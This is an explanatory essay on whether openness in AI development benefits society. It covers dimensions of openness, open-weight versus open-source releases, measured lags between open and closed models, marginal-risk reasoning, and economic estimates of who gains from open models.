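# Is openness in AI good for society, and for whom? How to weigh the release of code, research, data and information about capabilities

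## What can be opened, and what the question asks

Openness in artificial intelligence means giving outsiders access to an AI developer's source code, research findings, datasets and trained models, and to information about what its systems can do. Developers differ widely in how much they share. As of December 2026, the most capable models are closed, meaning that outsiders can use them only through a service run by the developer or a partner, or not at all. Open-weight models, which anyone may download, run and modify, are less capable than these. People disagree about whether such releases benefit society, partly because they use the word "openness" for several different acts.

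The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) was, he believed, the first direct academic treatment of the question. Bostrom asked whether more openness than already exists would make the world better or worse. That differs from asking whether openness benefits the developer. A laboratory may publish because it likes the prestige, or because good researchers want to build reputations and avoid employers who forbid publishing. Those are sound reasons for the laboratory, but they don't show whether publishing is good for anyone else.

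### What goes into a model

A modern AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from a very large set of numbers, called weights, rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. In a language model, the written code specifies how to combine input text with the weights to calculate a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Before training, the weights are arbitrary and the predictions are useless. Training code then runs the model over an enormous body of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. After trillions of tokens, the predictions reflect grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning.

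*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), a report on six models built at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes the process in unusual detail. The team trained the largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing, then on about 1.9 trillion more of carefully chosen material with much longer documents. It then trained five specialist versions, for search, office work, using software tools, scientific reasoning and following instructions. Each specialist attempted tasks, a checking program scored the results, and the training strengthened whatever had succeeded. The team merged the five sets of weights into one and finished with a round of training on worked demonstrations. The result is a file of about 379 billion numbers at two bytes each, or 758 gigabytes.

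A model needs code, data, computing power and research ideas. The ideas are the many decisions about design and method that developers reach through experiment. Code, data and ideas cost almost nothing to copy, and one person's use of them doesn't leave less for others. But a chip in use for one company's training run is unavailable for another's. This is why weights matter so much. Producing them took computing power, but whoever downloads them can skip the training and pay only for the hardware to run the model.

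### The dimensions of openness

Bostrom distinguished openness about source code, science (algorithms and findings), data, safety techniques, capabilities, and goals. He grouped a developer's expectations of further progress with capabilities, and its plans and how it governs itself with goals. He called openness "a vector with multiple dimensions that each admits of degrees", so a developer can be very open on one dimension and much less open on another. None of these dimensions has an obvious maximum. Bostrom remarked that even the most open laboratory of 2016 could have gone further by putting always-on webcams and microphones in its meeting rooms, or by hiring out its staff as consultants to groups working on similar problems.

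Bostrom's list does not include trained weights as a separate item. His arguments about source code apply to weights only in part, because someone who obtains the weights does not have to find data and pay for training, as someone with only the code would. Anyone using his framework today has to add weights as a further dimension, probably the one people now argue about most.

Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, drew a useful distinction between technical and strategic information. Technical information (papers, data and code) helps outsiders build a system. Strategic information (goals, forecasts, timelines and the membership of ethics boards) mostly helps them prepare for a system or object to it. A developer can share one kind freely while restricting the other. Among technical information, papers and data seemed to her safer to share than code, because it is hard to rebuild a working system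 from a description. She also suggested that a laboratory might publish the code that specifies its AI's aims while withholding the code that pursues them. That suggestion fits current language models less well, because their aims emerge from training data and from how their attempts at tasks are scored, rather than being stated in a short passage of readable code.

### Open weights and open source

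For ordinary software, "open source" has a settled meaning: anyone may read, change and pass on the source code. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) points out that AI has no exact counterpart to source code. The term could refer to the training data, from which the weights derive, or to the weights themselves, which people actually modify. The paper also separates the model (datasets, code and weights) from the system around it, which includes standing instructions, a user interface, content filters and hardware. The company that serves a closed model controls both. A person who downloads weights gets the model without the surrounding system and decides which filters, if any, to put back.

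The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open source software, published a definition of open source AI in 2024. An AI system qualifies if anyone may use it for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To make this possible in practice, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

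Requiring data information rather than the data itself is a compromise. A writer for All Things Open, a site about open source software, pointed out that European law lets developers train on some copyrighted text but not redistribute it. A duty to publish every dataset would also exclude any system trained on private medical records. The Initiative still expects developers to release all the training data they legally can, according to its explanatory note, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*.

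An open-weight release may include only the weights. With these, the holder can run the model on private hardware, choose a company to host it, or fine-tune it, which means training it further on the holder's own data. But the holder cannot trace a behaviour back to its origin in training. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) gives the example of Olmo, a fully open model from the research institute Ai2. Researchers inserted new information into Olmo's training data and watched the model memorise and forget it. The Initiative exists to promote open source, so its preference is no surprise, but the experiment did require the dataset and the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training).

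Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, shows what developers of open models usually publish and what they withhold. Moonshot AI published the model's weights, which are 2.8 trillion numbers according to its *Kimi K3* model page. It also published a technical report and parts of its infrastructure code, including tools for running AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. It did not publish the training data. When it announced the model earlier that month, it disclosed neither its datasets nor its training methods, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, and left the methods for the later report.

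The licence also requires any company that sells access to models, and whose group has revenue of more than 20 million dollars over twelve months, to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. That condition alone would make the licence fail the Initiative's test, whatever Moonshot did about data. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, the programmer Willison (2026) gave Moonshot credit for consistently writing "open weight" and not claiming "open source".

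K3 is typical of open releases. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable ones and found none that came with the data recipe the Initiative's definition calls for. The K2 models appeared after that count, and their developers published 380 checkpoints, the logs of 58 training runs, 17 code repositories and 21.6 terabytes of training data. For the later stages of training, however, they supplied programs that regenerate the data instead of the data itself. Other developers fall in between, such as Nvidia, which releases much but not all of the data behind its Nemotron models, as Lambert (2026) noted in *Open Language Models*. The K2 models are more open than K3 but, for now, weaker. On Toolathlon-Verified, a test of tool use, the K2 Team reports 65.3 for its largest model, and Moonshot reports 76.5 for K3.

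We therefore can't predict much about a release's effects from the word "open". K3 and the largest K2 model are about equally open to someone who wants to use a model, for good or ill, and K3 is the more useful of the two. But K3 is nearly closed to a scientist who wants to know how training data shapes behaviour.

### From open research to a closed frontier

When Bostrom wrote in 2016, the leading developers shared most of what they found. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, often with code. This changed as models became more capable. OpenAI at first held back the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, citing possible misuse, and never released the weights of its successor, GPT-3. Other developers then revived open weights. Lambert's timeline of important releases starts with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023,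 and its entries for 2026 are all Chinese. By December 2026 Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2 was the most capable publicly available model, and the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind it by the measure in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Anyone has been able to deploy Kimi's weights since early November, as TechNode reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot first cut the hacking material from the training data, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), so a developer can also adjust a model before opening it. The further step towards openness that Bostrom asked about meant a little more publishing by laboratories that already published a lot, but it may now mean releasing a finished model close to the best in existence.

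### One developer's choice and a general rule

Moonshot released K3 voluntarily. Evaluating that decision is different from evaluating a law that would require all developers to release their models, or forbid them to. Governments do consider such laws, and according to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and declined to adopt one.

Bostrom argued that voluntary openness has a better chance of speeding up progress than the same amount of compulsory openness. If a law, a regulation or a professional norm pushes all developers towards openness, existing ideas spread faster and fewer teams duplicate each other's work. But each developer also expects to earn less from its next idea, because rivals will be free to copy it, and so may invest less in finding it. If a single developer opens its work at its own expense, the ideas still spread, and the other developers keep most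 of their reason to invest because they can still profit from their own secrets.

The contrast depends on Bostrom's explicit assumption that the money the generous developer gives up would otherwise have gone to consumption with no effect on technology. An AI company would more likely have spent it on its next model. A free product can also take customers from rivals and so weaken their incentives to innovate. Bostrom cited an economic model by Gilles Saint-Paul in which, for some parameter values, philanthropic innovation displaces so much commercial innovation that growth falls. And if enough developers individually choose openness, they create the norm whose effects were in question. Still, the distinction guards against two common mistakes: treating good results from one company's release as strong evidence for compelling every company to follow, and treating the damage compulsion would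 likely do to investment as strong evidence against a single release.

### The control problem and the political problem

Bostrom was mainly concerned with AI far more capable than the systems of 2016, at roughly human level across the board or well beyond it. Two problems then become most important. The control problem is how to design AI systems so that they do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that the people or institutions that such AI empowers use it for the common good. Solving one does not solve the other. A tyrant could use a perfectly obedient system to do great harm, and a well-meaning democratic government could lose control of a system it did not understand.

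Failure to solve either problem could be permanent, so both carry existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of an irreversible loss of most of what humanity could have become). Openness may ease or worsen each problem. Outside experts with access to a system may find dangers that its makers missed, but a developer whose rivals have the same code may feel unable to stop and look for them. Wide access makes it harder for one group to monopolise the benefits of AI, but it may also make it harder for the world to coordinate.

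### The order of judgement

Weighing any release starts with the baseline, meaning what people could already do without it. Publishing a model that is worse than one already free to download changes little. The next step is to consider the immediate benefits and misuse, and who is helped or harmed. Published research, code and datasets need separate treatment here because they are useful to different people than finished models are. The last step is to consider the slower effects on investment, the speed of progress, how closely developers compete, whether a leader can pause without losing its lead, what the public and governments know in advance, and who ends up holding power.

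The ethical question of whose welfare counts comes after these, because one must estimate the effects of openness before weighing them. Bostrom also began with the near term, partly because many of the people who make these decisions care about nothing later. Almost any increase in openness looked beneficial to him in the short run. But the long-run answer could depend on whether one gives priority to people now alive, who may gain a great deal if advanced AI arrives sooner, or counts future generations equally, in which case existential risk outweighs nearly everything else. The questions of how far to open, when, and who should decide come last, since a developer who has found openness harmful in one dimension may still have good reason for it in another.

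## Working out what a release adds to what is already available

Suppose a developer publishes a model that is good at finding flaws in software, and break-ins to company networks rise over the following year. The release caused only the part of that rise that would not have happened without it. The number of break-ins in the year before the release is a poor estimate of how many would have happened without it, because rivals would have kept improving their models anyway.

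People subtract what was already available more often when they estimate a release's harms than when they estimate its benefits. The harm that a release adds to what people could already do is called marginal risk, but the same reasoning also lowers the estimate of the benefits. If a hospital could have used a rival's model that was nearly as good, it gained only the small difference between the two models from the release.

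Working out what a release adds means estimating when other people would get the same ability without it, and on what terms, as well as listing the models available today. The terms matter even if an equally capable closed model is already on sale, because the company behind it sets the price and can watch for misuse, ban a customer or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, gives some costs. A long simulated cyberattack cost about 85 dollars with Anthropic's closed model Opus 4.5. An attempt of the same length cost an estimated 46 dollars with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which got about as far.

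### How abilities spread without a release

Other developers may discover the same thing on their own. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies a long list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. They conjectured that the time needed to solve it must grow exponentially with the number of variables. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each announced on 26 October 2026 that its models had refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic's model had found the core of its method ten days before the announcements.

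If either company had kept its proof secret, the public would have learned the result from the other at about the same time. But same-day announcements can make two discoveries look closer together than they were, since a company that hears of a rival's result has a reason to hurry. Both companies were also at the frontier, so we can infer little from this case about how soon a weaker developer would have found a proof. The result also gave nobody a new practical ability, because Anthropic's method beats trying every combination only for puzzles with more than 10^10000 variables.

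Hacking is a more practical example. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it did in three of ten attempts. Within weeks OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had done it in two of ten, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Again both developers were at the frontier, and both models were closed. A rival's closed model ends a monopoly without making the ability available to everyone.

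Ideas also spread when staff and interns move between organisations, which Bostrom considered an important channel. He also noted that copying an idea takes time and effort even when its originator explains it freely, so the originator keeps a brief monopoly. An engineer who moves to a rival therefore shortens the rival's delay but does not eliminate it.

A developer can also imitate a closed model by training its own on that model's answers, a technique called distillation. The Decoder reported that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of doing this with Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. K3 scored well on general tests but poorly on hacking. One explanation, according to The Decoder, is that the copied answers mostly concerned general knowledge, programming and similar work. If the accusation is true, imitation passes on the skills that the copied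 answers contain but not others, and a developer who sells access to a closed model is already releasing a small part of what it can do.

Theft can be more complete, since a thief who copies the weights has the whole model. But a spy agency that stole a model would have little reason to post it online, so the theft would raise the baseline only for the thief. Releasing the same model publicly could then add nothing for the foreign government that stole it, but a great deal for a criminal gang or a small laboratory.

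Finally, training a model to a given level of ability gets cheaper. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train the GPT-4 of March 2023. DeepSeek-V3, whose weights the Chinese company DeepSeek published 21 months later, scored higher on Epoch's index of general ability, although its training took less than a sixth as many operations. Running a model also gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. So even if nobody leaked, copied or stole anything, more groups could afford to build a given ability each year. A developer that withholds a model can usually delay public access to its abilities but can't prevent it for good.

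### Measuring the lag

The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model reaching it, and it reflects the combined speed of these routes. AISI measures the lag by finding a closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight one, then counting the months between their releases. Its July 2026 estimate used 70 short hacking problems, ranging from ones a data analyst could solve to ones that required ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February. AISI also tested it on the simulated company network, where an attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier.

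That is how AISI estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in its earlier tests of open-weight models released from January to September 2025. AISI trusted the network result less because it had few such networks, and none had active defenders. It also did not try especially hard to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be a little shorter. The estimate covers only hacking, and it came too early to show how fast open-weight developers would match the leap that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

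Epoch AI measures general ability with an index that combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. The test for having caught up was generous, because the open-weight model had to come out ahead in only 5% of the scores recalculated from random resamples of the benchmark results. When Epoch used the same models and data but required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

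Epoch thinks its figure may be too low for other reasons. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more to the public ones. Closed developers also don't always release their best models, and Epoch can't score a model that nobody outside the developer has tested. AISI's estimate has a known bias in the opposite direction, so one can't simply average the two.

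For hacking alone, Epoch found in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The best open-weight model at the time, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160 points, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The leading closed models had by then reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

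A model can lag behind closed models by different amounts in different abilities. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 resembled a closed model from December 2025 in overall ability but one from February 2026 in hacking. Even within hacking, the lag depends on the task. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes 41 tasks based on real flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. On average, the strongest closed models wrote an attack that could run any code they chose in 20 of the 41 tasks, while K3 did so in none. But K3 completed the 32-step network attack once in ten attempts, so it looks much further behind on the Chrome tasks than on the network attack.

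AISI's most recent measurement, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), dates from December and compared Moonshot's newest open-weight model with a closed Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks. On the easiest, which had up-to-date antivirus software, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026). Neither broke into the hardest network, which had no known weakness, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models did in every run they completed.

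Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and its weights followed a little later, so AISI concluded that the lag had broadly held. With only 10 to 12 attempts per network, AISI could have missed a modest difference between the models. It also didn't test whether the models could write new exploits, the task on which K3 had done very badly in July. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that the company had deliberately held back the model's hacking ability, so the measured lag partly reflects what Moonshot chose to release and doesn't show how quickly it could have caught up if it had tried.

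It is harder to tell whether the lag is shrinking than how long it is. AISI's figure for the lag in hacking fell between 2025 and July 2026, while Epoch's figure for general ability rose slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against measuring models from every period with one fixed set of benchmarks. The measured gap almost disappears on an old test that most models can pass, and is very large on a new one that only the best can attempt.

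### From the lag to the months brought forward

To judge a release, we need to know how many months sooner it gives the public an ability. For a developer at the closed frontier, the lag between closed and open-weight models is a reasonably good estimate. If Anthropic or OpenAI published the weights of its best model on the day it went on sale, the public would have those weights roughly four to seven months before an open-weight developer released a comparable model.

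For a developer that already publishes its weights, the number is usually smaller. It depends on how soon another open-weight developer would publish something as good. Z.ai released GLM-5.1 on 7 April 2026, and Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April. Epoch AI's index gives them 150 and 152 points, with wide margins of error. If Z.ai had withheld its model and Moonshot had kept to its schedule, the public would have waited 13 days for an equivalent. Moonshot might have been slower without that competitor, so 13 days is a low estimate, though it is far below the lag.

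Let m be the number of months by which a release brings public access forward. Let B be the benefit of each month of access and H the harm, in the same units. To a first approximation, the effect of the release is

m × (B − H).

Suppose access to a model brings a benefit of 10 and a harm of 4 per month, numbers chosen only for illustration. Bringing access forward by one month then gives a net benefit of 6, and by six months, 36. If the harm is 14 instead, the net harm is 4 for one month and 24 for six. The number of months changes the size of the result but never turns a loss into a gain. So if others would soon have published the same thing, a harmful release does less harm but is still harmful, and a good release does less good in the same proportion. A developer who says that its model will transform medicine, but that its dangers don't count because a rival would have published next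 month, is taking the rival's release into account for the harms but not for the benefits.

The formula assumes that the two futures are identical once the m months are over. They won't be if people would have used the time to prepare. Let P(m) be the later harm that m months of preparation would have prevented, so that the effect becomes

m × (B − H) − P(m).

In the earlier example, each month of early access brings a benefit of 10 and a harm of 4, a net gain of 6. But releasing early also takes away time that defenders could have used to fix flaws. One month may be too short for much repair work, so if waiting that long would have prevented only 3 units of later harm, the release still comes out ahead by 3. If waiting six months would have let defenders fix most of the serious flaws and prevent 50 units of harm, the release is worth 36 minus 50, a loss of 14, even though each month looked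 beneficial on its own. Early access can also have lasting benefits, such as when outside researchers find a defect in time for the next model, and these should be counted too.

### "It would have come out anyway"

Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, published in June 2026 by the security newsletter Risky Business, argued that open-weight models were making such restrictions pointless. It interpreted the security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as believing that powerful hacking tools could no longer be kept from malicious users, and it agreed.

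This forecast was sound, but it was still some months from coming true. In AISI's tests, the best open-weight model of that June matched closed models from before Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, dates the arrival of comparable models with weak safeguards to about five months after Mythos Preview. By its account, the chosen defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software during the head start. Anthropic was defending its own policy and criticising a competitor's model, and some of those vulnerabilities may not have been repaired. Even so, the example shows how a true prediction that an ability will spread can be a bad reason to spread it now. Bostrom made a similar point about far more advanced AI, arguing that its earlier arrival would leave safety researchers less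 time to finish their work and institutions less time to improve.

The argument also fails when each release is used as the baseline for judging the next. Suppose that, without further open releases, the public would gain a dangerous ability in January 2028. One developer publishes a model that brings the date forward to December 2027 and points out, correctly, that a month is not much. A second developer measures from December and moves the date to November. After six such releases, the public has the ability half a year early, though each release looked unimportant. If each month brings a loss of 4 units, as in the example with a harm of 14, the six releases together bring a loss of 24, not counting any lost preparation.

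The test results show something like this. On the 32-step network, GLM-5.2 got to step 11 on average in June, and K3 got to step 17 in July. By November anyone could download a model that sometimes broke into a network with antivirus software. Each release looks like an ordinary step when compared with the previous open-weight model, or when measured by a lag that hardly changes, but the change from what the public could do in June is large.

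An assessment should measure a whole series of releases from the same starting date and check whether a rival's plans are independent of the developer's own. If two developers each publish because they expect the other to, their reasoning is circular, since both might have waited. A government considering a rule for all developers can't use their current plans as its baseline, because the rule would change those plans. But a single developer can fairly treat its own release as adding little when a comparable model is already free to download, or when a rival will publish one within weeks regardless and nobody would have used those weeks to prepare.

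## Estimating the immediate gains, and who receives them

Any estimate of B, the benefit of each month of access, starts from the cost of serving one more user. Economists call software and ideas non-rival goods, because one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. If a thousand clinics already use a program that reads X-rays, serving another costs little more than the computing power. A price well above that cost turns away users who would have gained more from the program than it cost to serve them.

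In the summer of 2025, closed models cost an average of 1.86 dollars per million tokens and open-weight models 0.23, according to *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). Suppose that running either kind costs 0.23 dollars per million tokens. A small company that values a million tokens at one dollar won't buy them at the closed price. At the open-weight price, it buys them and gains 77 cents, and nobody loses. A larger company that was already paying 1.86 dollars saves 1.63 by switching, but the closed developer loses the same amount in profit. This saving is a transfer, so it affects who benefits but adds nothing to the total gain, at least if we ignore what the developer would have done with the profit.

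Bostrom called gains like the small company's an improvement in static efficiency, meaning that people make better use of existing technology. He expected more openness to bring such gains almost at once, but he thought they would be small because so much AI research was already public when he wrote.

### Open source software as a precedent

Ordinary open source software has been around for decades, so economists have had more time to value it. The best-known attempt is *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou. They had data on the software libraries that tens of thousands of firms use and scans of nearly nine million websites, according to the technology news site The Stack. The packages are free, so the researchers couldn't add up prices. They counted the lines of code in each package and used COCOMO II, a standard formula for programming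 labour, to estimate what it would cost to write the package again.

Writing all the widely used packages once would cost 4.15 billion dollars. If every firm had to write its own copy of whatever it uses, the total cost would be 8.8 trillion dollars. The second figure is about 2,100 times the first because so many firms use the same code.

The figure of 8.8 trillion dollars is far more than users would really have lost without open source software, because it assumes that each firm would have written its own replacement. Without free web servers, most firms would have bought a server program from a company that wrote it once and sold it many times, and some would have done without. The estimate that firms would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software rests on the same assumption. *The Supply and Demand Side Economic Value of Open Source Software* (2024) also leaves out operating systems,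 a large category, which lowers its estimates. Even under these assumptions, the paper gives a wide range of 2.6 to 13.2 trillion dollars.

According to the same summary, about 3,000 programmers wrote the code behind 96% of the value to users. Among industries, professional, scientific and technical services gained the most, while agriculture and mining gained little.

### What open-weight models save their users

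A large AI model costs far more to run than a typical software library, so the price of running it is a more natural measure than the cost of writing it again. Nagle and Yue took their prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes customers' requests to hundreds of models. For each closed model in use each week from June to August 2025, they looked for an open-weight model that scored higher on a benchmark and cost less. When they found one, they calculated how much customers would have saved by switching to it entirely.

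OpenRouter's customers spent about 49 million dollars over those 14 weeks, and by the middle estimate they could have saved 34 million. Nagle and Yue applied that proportion to the whole market for this kind of access, which they put at 35.1 billion dollars in 2025, and got potential savings of 24.8 billion dollars a year. Other ways of matching models and sizing the market gave between 20.1 and 48.3 billion.

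Customers did not save this money. To estimate what open-weight models had actually saved people, Nagle and Yue reversed the exercise, removing the open-weight models and moving their users to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. Spending rose by only 1.0 to 3.5% of the marketplace's revenue, or 350 million to 1.23 billion dollars a year for the whole market. That is roughly 30 to 100 million dollars a month, which is much closer to B. But this is the value of all open-weight models together, and a single release adds only its advantage over the best one already available.

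Both figures are rough. OpenRouter handled about 1% of the market or less, and its customers are probably more willing than most to change models. Benchmarks also miss things that customers pay for, such as reliability, tone and legal recourse against the supplier. A company that kept its closed model because it worked better would not have gained by switching. Nagle and Yue acknowledged this, and also noted that some customers could have saved by moving to a newer, cheaper closed model. Their method also leaves out gains, including those from use on private hardware, fine-tuned models and ideas that other developers pick up. They thought these might be larger than the gains they measured. Nagle is affiliated with the Linux Foundation, which supports open source projects.

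Many customers have since moved to open-weight models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) estimates that weekly use on OpenRouter rose from 7.5 trillion tokens in January 2026 to 58 trillion in July. The share going to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% to 23%, yet their volume nearly tripled. In August, eight of the ten most used models were open-weight, according to Mozilla. If open-weight models had mainly taken customers from closed ones, the closed models' volume would probably have shrunk. The growth seems to come more from buyers like the small company in the example, which buys tokens it would not have bought at the old price.

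Tokens are a poor measure of value, however. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that customers tend to use open-weight models for large volumes of low-value work and closed ones for high-value work. The price advantage of open models is also smaller among the most capable models. Taboga found that running the same set of tests cost $2,437 with Kimi K3, $3,443 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 with Anthropic's Fable 5, but K3 ran at less than half the speed of the other two. In August DeepSeek, whose models had been among the cheapest, at least doubled its output price. The savings in 2026 were probably still well above those of 2025, but scaling the old estimate by the growth in tokens would overstate them.

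### Gains that do not show up in the price

A hospital that is not allowed to send patient records to an outside company can download a model and run it in its own building. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan and Hatgis-Kessell, 2026) estimates that current models could save substantial time on at least half of workers' tasks in 47% of American occupations. Apart from the limits of chatbots themselves, the main obstacles to saving more time were privacy and firms' proprietary systems. This finding supports private hosting only indirectly, because a closed developer can also offer contracts that protect data, and downloading a model does not connect it to a firm's other software.

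Private hosting also leaves some worries about security. In Mozilla's 2026 survey of 1,411 developers, 26% named security, privacy or compliance as a challenge with open models, almost as many as the 27% who named the cost of computing. Taboga points out that banks, hospitals and public bodies often want a supplier they can hold liable, which they don't get by downloading a model.

Open weights also let people adapt a model to needs too small to interest a large company. Mozilla gives the example of a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. But open-weight models don't serve small languages well by default. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) tested models in European languages and found that all seven open-weight models tended to do worse in languages used in smaller economies, although the correlation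 was statistically significant for only two. The commercial systems showed no consistent trend. A speaker of a small language may therefore get better service from a closed model until somebody pays to adapt an open one, which is why the paper recommends public funding.

Someone who has the weights can also keep using a model after its developer raises the price, retires it or goes out of business. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions shortly after announcing K3 because it could not meet demand. With a closed model, the people it turned away would have had to wait. Once the weights were public, other companies could offer K3 too, and NVIDIA now does. Like insurance, this gain is worth something even if the supplier never fails, but price comparisons don't include it.

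Research on the models themselves is even harder to value. Outsiders can question a closed model, but they can't examine its internal calculations or change some of its weights and see what happens. A method that works on an open-weight model may later help developers of closed models too, so the benefit can last longer than the months of earlier access that a release provides. Security defenders also gain from open models, but their use has to be weighed together with attackers' use.

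### Who can run a leading model

Private hosting, adaptation and continued use all depend on being able to run the model. Moonshot's announcement of the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the Kimi website, describes it as K3 with further training, so it should be about the same size. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights). If each takes up 4 bits, and there are 8 bits in a byte, the memory needed is

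2.8 × 10^12 × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 × 10^12 bytes,

or 1,400 gigabytes. Four bits per parameter is already very compact, and it's the format in which Moonshot supplies K3's weights, according to a user's post on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The scaling factors stored with the weights, and the text the model is working on, need some memory on top.

K3 uses only some of its parameters for each token. It has 896 groups of weights, called experts, and selects 16 of them for each token, plus two that it always uses. In total, it uses about 104 billion parameters per token, or 52 gigabytes at 4 bits each. This greatly reduces the calculation needed but not the memory, because the next token may need different experts. All 1,400 gigabytes have to be in memory that can be read quickly, or the model becomes very slow.

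A good laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory could hold about 2% of the model. A server with eight AI chips of 80 gigabytes each, a common design a few years ago, has 640 gigabytes, so the model would need three such servers. A server with eight newer chips of 288 gigabytes each has 2,304 gigabytes, enough to hold the whole model. That server costs several hundred thousand dollars, and the owner also has to pay for electricity and skilled staff to run it. A government, a large hospital group or a well-funded university could afford this, but a village school or a ten-person company could not.

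Far more people can run smaller models. In November 2026, Willison was running one with 27 billion parameters on a laptop. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up only 13.5 gigabytes. But smaller models are also weaker. In September, the best model that could run on a single chip scored 23 points below the leader on an index where K3 scored 57, according to figures from Mozilla and Taboga.

Most people who want to use K3 itself will pay a company that hosts it. At Moonshot's launch prices of 3 dollars per million input tokens and 15 dollars per million output tokens, a job that reads 200,000 tokens and writes 20,000 costs 90 cents. These customers benefit from any saving on price, and they can switch hosts if they're unhappy with one. But their data still goes to an outside company, so they don't get the privacy of running the model on their own hardware.

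### Where the money goes

A developer that releases a model doesn't necessarily profit from it, at least at first. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) used data from Hugging Face to estimate how developers decide how open to be. The short-term benefits of openness to developers were less than half of the immediate costs, so developers must be hoping for later gains. Until then, they bear part of the cost of providing a model that benefits others.

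Some of the gains from open models go to companies that sell what people need to use them. Taboga argues that when one layer of a technology becomes cheap, profits tend to move to the layers around it, as they did when free software spread in the 1990s. In AI, those layers are most likely to be chips and data centres. After DeepSeek published its cheap and capable R1 model in January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17% within days because investors thought AI would need fewer chips. But Nvidia's revenue reached 82 billion dollars in the three months to April 2026, up from 44 billion a year earlier. Closed developers were also buying huge numbers of chips, so open-weight models can't explain all of this growth.

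The clearest losers are companies that sell a similar model and little else. Around the announcement of K3, shares in Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, fell 35%, and those of its Chinese rival MiniMax fell 17%. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop open-weight models but have other large businesses, fell by about 1%. Taboga warns against attributing these falls to K3 alone, since investors were also reacting to a wider fall in chip stocks and to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran.

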